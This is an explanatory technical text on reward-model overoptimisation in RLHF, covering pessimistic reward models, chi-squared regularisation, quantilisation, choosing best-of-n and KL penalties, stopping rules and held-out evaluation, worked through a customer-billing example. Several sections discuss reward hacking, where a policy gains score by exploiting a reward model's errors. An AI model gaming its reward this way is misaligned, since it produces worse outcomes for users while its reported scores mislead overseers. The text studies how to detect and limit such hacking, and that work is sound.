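$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;r(a^*)-L(\hat a)\;\le\;r(a^*)-L(a^*)\;=\;\big[r(a^*)-\hat r(a^*)\big]+u(a^*)\;\le\;2u(a^*)$$

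The first step holds because the chosen reply is worth at least its lower bound, and the second holds because no other reply has a higher lower bound. The last step uses the margin on the best reply's estimate.

Regret is therefore at most $2u(a^*)$, twice the uncertainty about the best reply, however wrong the estimator is about the others, provided that the margins are wide enough to cover the errors. Choosing the reply $\hat a$ with the highest raw estimate instead gives a limit of $u(a^*)+u(\hat a)$, and a search for high estimates tends to find replies with a large $u(\hat a)$.

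κ must be at least 0.60 × √10 = 1.90 for A's error on e to fall within its margin. At that value, the margin for d is 0.30 and the limit on regret is 0.60. The rule picks c at this setting, so the actual regret is 0.10, well below the limit, as is usual with worst-case limits.

The argument also works if $a^*$ is any other reply. So a company with almost no data on the best reply will still choose one nearly as good as the best of the replies it has plenty of data on. Theorists call this data requirement *single-policy* coverage, because the data need to represent only one good policy. Without a conservative objective, similar guarantees usually require *all-policy* coverage, which means adequate data on every policy the search could choose.

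### A good fit that leads to a bad choice

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended this argument to preference data in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, then estimates the weights accurately in the directions that the comparisons cover, but they prove that the policy that maximises the estimated reward can still be poor.

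Their counterexample has four responses, which one can restate as replies with or without an apology and with or without a link. An apology lowers the true value by 1 and a link raises it by 0.1, so the best reply has a link and no apology. Raters compare the reply containing both an apology and a link against the reply containing only an apology hundreds of times, but they compare the apology-only reply against the plain reply only once.

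In that single comparison, the rater prefers the apology with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If so, maximum likelihood gives apologies a positive weight and recommends an apologetic reply, with a regret of at least 1. More comparisons between the two apologetic replies don't reduce this 27% risk. Validation would hardly reveal the problem either, since almost every held-out comparison would also be about the link.

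*Pessimistic maximum likelihood* starts from the same fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data. It values each policy under the least favourable of these. For linear rewards, this gives

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is the feature vector of a reference response. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared responses differed in each direction, and the small number λ keeps the calculation defined in directions with no data. The factor f shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The penalty is large for policies that differ from the reference in ways that raters have rarely compared.

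In the example, the plain reply is the reference. The data include hundreds of comparisons that measure the effect of adding a link, so the reply with only a link gets a small penalty. Both apologetic replies get a large penalty because the estimated value of an apology comes from a single comparison. The pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. Maximum likelihood's error in the covered directions shrank as the data grew, but the policy based on it remained poor.

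The guarantee requires the data to cover the difference between the best policy's features and the reference's. Under the same coverage, no other method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

Language model rewards meet these assumptions only loosely. A neural network's features change during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when they do. The constant in their guarantee also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, so the theory is more useful for identifying which data a developer needs than for setting the penalty.

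### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can instead build caution into the reward model and then optimise it as usual. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose this procedure:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on preference data.
2. Use it to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt.
3. Adjust the reward model to give those responses lower scores relative to the reference policy's responses, while still fitting the preference data.
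4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the adjusted model.
5. Train the final policy on the resulting scores.

Steps 2 to 4 minimise

$$\big[V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+w\,\mathcal L(r)$$

where $V_r$ is a policy's average score under reward model r, $\pi_r$ is the best-of-64 policy for that model, and $\mathcal L$ is its loss on the preference data. The weight w limits how far the scores can fall.

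A simplified version shows why this penalises rare replies. Suppose each reply has its own score, the loss is the sum of squared errors, and the policy always sends one rare reply with n records. Lowering that reply's score by δ reduces the first term by about δ and adds wnδ² to the second. The total is lowest when δ is about 1/(2wn), so a reply with 10 records has its score lowered four times as much as one with 40.

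Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1 billion parameters. They used a larger language model to judge how often each policy's summary was better than one written by a person.

| Reward model used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. The policy trained on the pessimistic model without a penalty had a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference policy, compared with about 10 for the two penalised policies, so a large divergence is not always a sign of overoptimisation. But the best pessimistic result was practically tied with the ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty, and combining pessimism with a KL penalty lowered performance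 by almost five percentage points.

The gains were larger on film reviews, where the policy had to continue a review in a positive tone. The model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results, so the experiment could measure the true objective directly. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The models were small and the two tasks fairly simple, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

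*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also optimises a policy against the least favourable reward model that fits the data reasonably well, but it keeps the KL penalty. This method won 34.0% of comparisons in the summary test by Xu and colleagues. They attribute such results to excessive caution, though the two methods differ in other ways.

The same idea is useful outside language models. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced *conservative objective models* for design problems, in which an engineer has measurements of a fixed set of designs, such as proteins or robot shapes, and wants a better one. They train a network f to minimise

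$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\alpha\Big[\operatorname{mean} f(\tilde x)-\operatorname{mean} f(x_i)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a measured design, $y_i$ is its result, and $\tilde x$ is a design found by gradient ascent on f from a measured design. The second term lowers the network's predictions for the designs this search reaches, unless the measurements support those predictions. The final search should not go much further than the searches used in training, because f is conservative only where those searches reached.

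### Chi-squared regularisation

Limiting how far the policy moves from the data is another form of caution, and the choice of distance matters. The *chi-squared divergence* is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-1$$

If the reference policy produced the data and the estimator's mean squared error on them is M, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big|\sum_a\pi(a)\big(\hat r(a)-r(a)\big)\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2\big)M}$$

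The left side is the error in the policy's estimated value, so when the chi-squared divergence is small, an estimator that does well in validation also estimates the new policy's value accurately. The policy that always sends e has a divergence of 49. With A's mean squared error of 0.0072, the limit on the error is √((1 + 49) × 0.0072) = 0.60, which is exactly the amount by which A overrates e.

The KL divergence gives weaker protection because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the policy sends a reply than the existing mix does. With estimator A and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the company's best policy sends e 17% of the time. Its predicted value is 0.63, but its true value is 0.53, below that of the existing mix. With a chi-squared penalty set to give the same predicted value, the best policy sends e only 10% of the time and has a true value of 0.57. A reply's share grows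 exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but at most linearly under a chi-squared penalty.

The difference is much larger for heavy-tailed scores. The policy in the earlier heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues combined this idea with DPO in a method called χPO, whose guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. The practical evidence is less impressive. Xu and colleagues, who had to write their own version of χPO, found that it scored 39.2% on summaries against DPO's 38.8%, and 92.8 on film reviews against DPO's 95.0.

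Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of in the policy's probabilities. They penalise responses whose representations are outliers relative to those of the reference policy's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the representations normally vary in each direction. The penalty in pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same mathematical form. Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. The penalty lets the policy change its wording freely, but it can't detect an overrated response whose representation isn't an outlier.

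### Quantilisation

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit, *quantilisation*. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring action. Each action is then at most 1/q times as probable as under the reference policy. The expected amount of any harm, known or unknown, can therefore rise by at most the same factor.

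With estimator A and q = 0.1, the top tenth of the company's replies consists of all the e replies (2% of the total) and all the d replies (8%). The quantiliser therefore sends e 20% of the time and d 80%, for a true value of 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.60. That is better than the existing mix and much better than always sending e. But no value of q does better than 0.60 here, because A ranks e above d, so a quantiliser that sends d must also send e.

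Best-of-n similarly makes no response more than n times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Quantilisation gives the highest predicted score for a given cap on this increase. Both methods protect the company without any estimate of uncertainty, provided the reference policy rarely does serious harm. The protection weakens over many steps. If a policy quantilises each of 100 successive choices with q = 0.5, some sequences can become 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

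### Pessimism without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to make conservative, and methods such as χPO assume that the developer knows which policy produced the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often don't know this. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

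The PEPO method splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a policy on each part with a slightly cautious version of DPO. It then gives each response a weight equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale. If three policies give one response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and another 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11, the second response gets twice the weight of the first. Finally, PEPO rescales the weights to sum to one.

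Nobody can compute those weights for every possible response, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the probability of drawing it. It repeats this until it accepts a response, which takes five draws on average if the weights sum to 0.2 before rescaling. Sampling takes longer for prompts on which the policies disagree strongly. Barla and colleagues also offer a faster approximation that works one token at a time.

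PEPO provably needs only single-policy coverage when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and each response has its own probability. In the reported experiments, it improved on DPO for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had good results at 34 billion. Splitting the data makes the policies' sampling errors more independent, but the policies can still share errors from their common starting model or from the raters.

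### When uncertainty counts in an option's favour

Reward uncertainty can also raise an option's value. Hahami and colleagues derive a bonus that mirrors their variance penalty. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The minus sign gives the penalty described earlier. The plus sign comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. High rewards raise this average more than low rewards reduce it, because the exponential function curves upwards. For a response with μ = 0.70, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the adjusted reward is 0.50 with the penalty and 0.90 with the bonus.

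The bonus depends on averaging the exponential of the reward. Someone who wants the highest expected reward would use μ, with no bonus or penalty. The Bayesian derivation is therefore a weak reason to favour uncertain replies in a policy that will never change.

A better reason is that trying an uncertain reply produces information. If the company had to choose permanently between d and e, it should choose e only if A is more than 83% likely to be right. Now suppose it will serve 1,000 customers, and sending e to the first 25 would reveal which estimator is right. If A is right, the company sends e to everyone and solves 100 more problems than it would with d. If B is right, it solves about 12.5 fewer problems among the first 25 customers and then switches to d. Trying e is therefore worthwhile if A has more than an 11% chance of being right.

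A penalty therefore suits a policy that the company can't easily monitor or reverse, while a bonus suits a short trial whose results will guide later choices. Zhu and colleagues make the related suggestion of asking raters to compare the responses whose differences the existing data cover least.

### What caution costs

A conservative objective can reject the best option when it is rare in the data. If the company had only 10 records of d instead of 40, d's lower bound at κ = 1 would be 0.38, below c's 0.50. The company would then send c and solve 10 percentage points fewer problems. Because it would stop sending d, it would also never collect the records that could correct this mistake. The guarantee only ensures results close to those of well-covered policies, so the remedy is to collect more data on promising rare replies.

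Maximising a lower bound can also reduce average performance in exchange for protection against bad outcomes. Suppose a trustworthy prior gives one reply an expected value of 0.60 with no uncertainty, and another 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the second reply's score to 0.55, so the first is chosen, which loses 0.05 on average. An analyst who trusts the prior should use the posterior mean unless bad outcomes are especially harmful. Pessimism makes more sense when nobody can defend a prior, or when a large search is likely to find the estimator's worst errors.

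The weight on the penalty is often arbitrary. In the billing example, any κ between 0.63 and 1.72 picks the best of the five replies, but the company can't know this without the true values. Theoretical guarantees like those of Zhu and colleagues help only a little because they contain unspecified constants. If the company tries many values of κ and keeps the one with the best validation result, the optimiser's curse returns. It is more useful to calculate the recommendation over a range of values. Here, that would show that the decision depends mainly on replies d and e, so the company should call customers who received them.

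The most serious objection to a penalty based on the number of records is that, like disagreement within an ensemble, it misses shared error. If raters overvalue reassuring messages, 10,000 ratings of those messages reduce the penalty at κ = 1 to 0.01 but do not correct the raters' bias. Limits such as quantilisation still cap how often the policy sends these messages.

Even for errors that a penalty could catch, the uncertainty estimates have to be realistic. Hahami and colleagues note that ordinary preference training gives the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99%, which makes the reward model's confidence less reliable. They suggest recording how confident each judge is and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

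### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative training can increase *reward hacking*, where a policy gains score by exploiting a reward model's errors. They used DPO to train a language model with 14 billion parameters at three strengths of conservatism (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each policy further against the average score of three small reward models, while measuring its accuracy on school maths problems. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

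The experiment is too weak to support that claim. Sahoo and colleagues report only one seed for each strength. Three unrelated results would rise or fall steadily by chance one time in three, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right. The penalty used in the second stage of training also depended on β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

The measure of damage has a more basic problem. At each step t, it starts from the gap

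$$\frac{\text{reward-model score at }t}{|\text{score at the start}|}-\frac{\text{maths accuracy at }t}{\text{accuracy at the start}}$$

and adds up only the positive gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. This could happen if the first measured accuracy was zero, because the calculation adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Any later correct answers would then make the gap hugely negative, and the run would appear to have little hacking whatever the reward models' scores did. The gaps were mostly negative overall, which means that the scaled reward was below the scaled accuracy. Reward hacking should produce the opposite.

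The proposed explanation doesn't fit the results either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes responses less varied, which leads the policy into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose during the second stage. In their appendix, they also derive that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition they set out to prove.

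The concern is still reasonable, because a cautious starting policy does not make later training cautious. If a developer then optimises that policy against an ordinary reward model with a weak penalty, the policy can move to responses the first stage avoided. A convincing test would use several seeds and the same second-stage penalty for every policy, and report the change in maths accuracy directly.

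## Deciding how hard to optimise

A conservative objective limits the harm a bad estimate can do, but someone still has to choose how hard to search. In the billing example, one can calculate the result of each choice.

### Best-of-n past its peak

Estimator A ranks the five reply types in order from a to e. Best-of-n therefore sends e whenever at least one of the n drafts is e, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It sends d when no draft is e but at least one is d, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ. The probabilities for c, b and a are 0.90ⁿ − 0.70ⁿ, 0.70ⁿ − 0.40ⁿ and 0.40ⁿ. Multiplying each probability by the reply's true value and collecting terms gives

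$$V(n)=0.20+0.50\,(0.98)^n-0.10\,(0.90)^n-0.05\,(0.70)^n-0.05\,(0.40)^n$$

| n | Share of d | Share of e | A's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 31% | 10% | 0.642 | 0.584 |
| 16 | 54% | 28% | 0.709 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.787 | 0.266 |

The true value peaks at n = 5, while A's estimate keeps rising. By n = 16, the company would do slightly better with no optimisation. A sixth draft adds 0.0074 on average by replacing a worse reply with a better one, but its 2% chance of being e subtracts 0.0077 on average.

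Choosing n well can't make up for a poor estimator. With estimator B, which ranks the replies correctly, the true value is 0.673 at n = 16 and keeps rising towards 0.70.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models, using the gold reward model described earlier. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and set the starting gold score to zero. The gold score then closely followed

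$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with different values of α and β for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning (RL). They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at up to n = 60,000. The RL formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for RL. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 drafts. Sixteen drafts already give 90% of the peak gain, and 1,000 drafts still give 95%. On a curve this flat, a small n saves a lot of computation and loses little of the gain. The billing curve falls much faster because a single terrible reply comes to dominate the selection.

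Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. RL with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that works for best-of-n can't be reused for PPO.

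### What later experiments changed

Coste and colleagues found the same pattern with open models and showed that ensembles can delay the decline. Other work suggests that a decline is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues optimised imperfect reward functions in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the environments and reward functions, so it doesn't carry over to language models.

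For language models, how hard to optimise depends heavily on the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers to school maths problems from a small language model. It compared best-of-n with a pessimistic method that applies chi-squared regularisation while sampling. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

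| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Best-of-n did harm only with the smallest reward model. With the two largest, even this extreme search was still well worth doing. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers report that method at its best setting but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

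### Choosing n

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable as it was under the reference policy. So if an estimator's mean squared error is M on the reference policy's responses, it is at most nM on the chosen responses, and the average error there is at most √(nM). For estimator A at n = 16, this limit is 0.34, and the actual overestimate is 0.17.

A small n has the opposite problem, since the drafts may not include a good response. Huang and colleagues combine the two risks. Let C measure how much more often a good policy gives its responses than the reference policy does. For always sending d, C is 1/0.08 = 12.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret relative to that policy is at most a constant times

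$$\frac{C\log(1/\sqrt M)}{n}+\sqrt{nM}$$

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Ignoring logarithms, the best n is proportional to $(C/\sqrt M)^{2/3}$, which makes the limit on regret proportional to $(CM)^{1/3}$. The pessimistic method's limit is proportional to $\sqrt{CM}$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Reducing M by a factor of 1,000 therefore divides the limit by 10 for best-of-n and by about 32 for the pessimistic method.

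Best-of-n comes close to this optimum when the good policy doesn't make any single response vastly more probable. This condition holds for the policy of always sending d and for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, which may explain why the two methods tied so often in the experiment. But n must still be set correctly, and nobody knows C or M for a particular prompt.

With some true scores, one can estimate the best n directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each response by its percentile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. The winner of n drafts has percentile density $nu^{n-1}$. If r(u) is the average true value at percentile u, the true value peaks where

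$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

For estimator A, the solution is n = 5.3, which rounds to the correct answer of 5. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation using a sample of responses that have both estimated and true scores.

The sample has to be large, because the estimate for a larger n depends on fewer of the responses. Under the formula used for logged data, 1,000 checked responses have an effective sample size of about 121 for n = 16 and only 20 for n = 100. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their plots show how much a well-chosen n can help, but a developer paying for human judgements would estimate the best n much less precisely.

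They also state a theorem that the true value either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point, whatever the true rewards are. This is too strong. Suppose one billing reply in 10,000 belongs to a sixth type, which A ranks highest and which solves 90% of problems. The true value then peaks near n = 5, falls to 0.22 near n = 250, and rises to 0.64 at n = 10,000. There is a single peak as n grows if the true value of replies first rises and then falls as their score increases, as it does for A's original five types.

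If n is already fixed, a developer can instead use *soft best-of-n*, which picks response i from the n drafts with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r_i}$. A small λ gives nearly random picks, and a large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with scores that were misleading only for the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

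### Choosing the KL penalty

β is again the strength of the KL penalty. With estimator A, the company's best policy has a true value of 0.549 at β = 0.25, 0.532 at β = 0.1 and 0.410 at β = 0.05. The best β barely improves on the existing mix, while best-of-n reaches a true value of 0.584.

Best-of-4 and the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 both have an estimated value of 0.63. The penalised policy has the lower true value, despite its lower KL divergence (0.42 nats against 0.59), because it sends e 17% of the time. Best-of-4 sends e only 8% of the time because it uses only the order of the scores.

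Published values of β are a poor guide, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Runs are easier to compare by the KL divergence they reach. A developer can try several values of β, each about a third of the one before, and have people judge the resulting policies.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

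Khalaf and colleagues introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, a way to preview the effects of different penalties without training a policy for each one. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. With percentiles in place of raw scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. The gap can be large for raw scores with an outlier like e.

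### Stopping on fresh labels

The most direct way to decide when to stop optimising is to check the true objective during optimisation. A developer saves the policy at regular intervals, collects new judgements of each saved version's responses, and returns to the best version once the judgements have clearly worsened.

The number of judgements needed depends on how far the true value falls. The company would need about 1,170 calls for each setting to distinguish the true values at n = 5 and n = 16 by two standard errors, but only about 18 to distinguish n = 5 from n = 100. A small number of fresh labels can therefore detect a large fall, but locating the exact peak would take an impractical number. The exact peak seldom matters, and here any n from 3 to 9 gives a true value within 0.01 of the best.

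In RL without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Checks made at regular step intervals are therefore roughly evenly spaced in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which suits the shape of the curves.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs no labels during optimisation, provided the developer can say how wrong the reward function might be. They describe a policy by a vector η, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is found by multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results, so every reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. The angle θ is the largest plausible angle between this direction for the estimated reward and for the true reward.

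Suppose the next step of optimisation makes an angle φ with the estimate's steepest direction. Its angle with the true reward's steepest direction could be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. This is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule therefore stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in estimated value}}{\text{distance moved in }\eta}<\sin\theta\times(\text{the fastest possible rate of gain})$$

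Optimisation eventually reaches this point because frequencies can't fall below zero. In the billing example, it can at first raise the score by replacing a and b. Once those are gone, it can raise the score only by replacing c and d with e.

For estimator C, which swaps a and b, the angle is about 11 degrees, so optimisation may continue while the score rises at more than 19% of its fastest rate. For A, the angle is 119 degrees and the rule can't guarantee any improvement, although best-of-5 improves on the existing mix. The angle gives every reply equal weight, so a large error counts as much on a rare reply as on a common one.

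In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, which is a large loss when four cases in five would never have declined without it. The rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be very harmful. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's θ is too small, and η would be difficult to compute for a language model.

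### Refitting on the current policy's responses

All of these controls keep the estimator fixed. A developer can instead collect new labels on the current policy's responses, refit the estimator, and continue optimising. The new labels fill gaps in the estimator's training data for the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

Suppose the company runs best-of-16 with estimator A for 200 customers and calls them all. About 55 will have received e, compared with 4 under the existing mix, so the standard error of e's success rate falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The refitted estimator will almost certainly rank e last. The trial does little harm, since best-of-16 solves nearly as many problems as the existing mix. With best-of-100, the same trial would leave about 56 more customers without a solution, so it is better to refit before optimising hard.

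Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

Each extra round adds less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

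Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting over four rounds. In each round, they used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, and for most versions of the procedure the gains slowed after the third, broadly as predicted. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version they tested.

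Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Some of that advantage may come from more data, since the final reward model learned from four times as many labels as one trained only on the latest round. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, though it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

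Four rounds of 1,000 two-minute comparisons take people about 133 hours. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews ways to reduce this time, such as rescoring stored behaviour with the new reward model, or asking people to compare only the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

Several methods from 2026 update the estimator during training instead of between rounds. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a further reason to do so. As a policy improves, its responses become closer in quality, and an estimator trained on earlier, more varied responses may no longer distinguish them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its scoring model on examples with human feedback at every iteration, before using it on the remaining data. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) has no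 fixed schedule and updates the scoring criteria when rewards stay saturated, meaning they no longer separate good responses from bad.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that needs no new labels. It gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each response and retrains a small part of the reward model at every step. R2M raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries, with little extra computation.

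However, R2M creates its training pairs by treating the response the reward model scores highest as the better one and the response it scores lowest as the worse one. In the billing example, that would train A to rank e above a. The results suggest that such updates help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but they can't be relied on to correct the score of a response it already overrates, which takes information from outside the model.

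### Signs that optimisation has gone too far

A rising score is no warning, since it rises whether or not the true value does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold score fell. Other measurements are more useful:

| Sign | Needs true outcomes? | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Success on newly checked replies falls | Yes | 0.58 at n = 5, 0.27 at n = 100 |
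| The estimate exceeds new results by a growing margin | Yes | 0.06 at n = 5, 0.52 at n = 100 |
| An estimator not used in the search gives lower scores | No | B's score falls from 0.67 at n = 5 to 0.35 at n = 100 |
| A rare kind of response becomes common | No | e rises from 2% to 28% at n = 16 |
| Average scores exceed those of responses known to be good | No | 0.709 at n = 16, against 0.70 for d |

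Only a fall in success on new replies shows directly that further optimisation is harmful. The gap between estimated and actual success starts to grow well before actual success peaks, because of the optimiser's curse. A second estimator won't reveal any error it shares with the first. A rare response that becomes common may be a good one, as d is at n = 16.

*CoRe* (2026), a study of video generation, tracked the gap between the average scores of generated and real videos. The gap grew during training when the reward model was fixed, and stayed near zero when the reward model was updated along with the generator. Measuring this gap requires no new human judgements, but equal scores don't prove equal quality, particularly if the reward model is poor at telling videos apart.

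The signs that don't require true outcomes are most useful for deciding what to check. In the billing example, all three point to reply e.

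## Checking what the chosen policy is worth

After deciding when to stop, the company still needs to know how many problems its new policy solves. It has several numbers that seem to measure this, but it has used all of them to make decisions.

Suppose the company tries best-of-n with estimator A at n = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, calls 100 customers at each setting, and keeps the setting with the highest success rate. The true value is about 0.58 at all five. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the highest of the five averages about 0.64. Even though the company called real customers and chose a good n, the success rate it reports is too high because of the optimiser's curse.

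The same problem affects the estimators' errors on their training data, the winning estimator's validation score and the optimised policy's estimated value, because the company used each to make a choice.

### Four sets of data

The company can avoid this problem by keeping some data out of every decision:

| Set | What the company does with it | Source in the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Fits the estimators | Existing records |
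| Choosing | Compares estimators, ensembles and penalties | Other existing records, and calls about replies on which the estimators disagree |
| Stopping | Picks n, the KL penalty or a saved version of the policy | Calls to customers who received optimised replies |
| Reporting | Measures the final policy once | Calls to new customers after the company has fixed the policy |

When records are scarce, cross-validation lets the company use the same records for fitting and choosing. Old records are less useful for stopping and reporting, because they contain few of the replies that the new policy sends most. Estimates from logged outcomes can help only where the log contains enough of those replies.

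The company should divide its data by customer, not by conversation. Otherwise, someone who writes three times about one bill could appear in three of the sets. Near-copies of a prompt cause the same problem for language models.

When the company starts work on its next version, it can add the reporting data to the fitting set, but then it needs new customers for the next report. It also needs new customers if a disappointing result leads it to change the policy. If a company separately tests ten policies and none is better than the reference policy, it still has a 22% chance of finding at least one that looks significantly better at the usual 5% level.

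### No unbiased estimate of the best option's value

Van Hasselt explains why no formula can, in general, correct the highest observed rate without new data. Suppose the company makes a fixed number of calls about two replies with success rates p and q. The average of any estimate is the sum, over all possible results, of the estimate times the probability of that result. This sum is a polynomial in p and q, so it is smooth everywhere. But the larger of p and q has a corner where p = q, so no estimate can match it on average for every p and q. Van Hasselt cites similar proofs for normal and other distributions.

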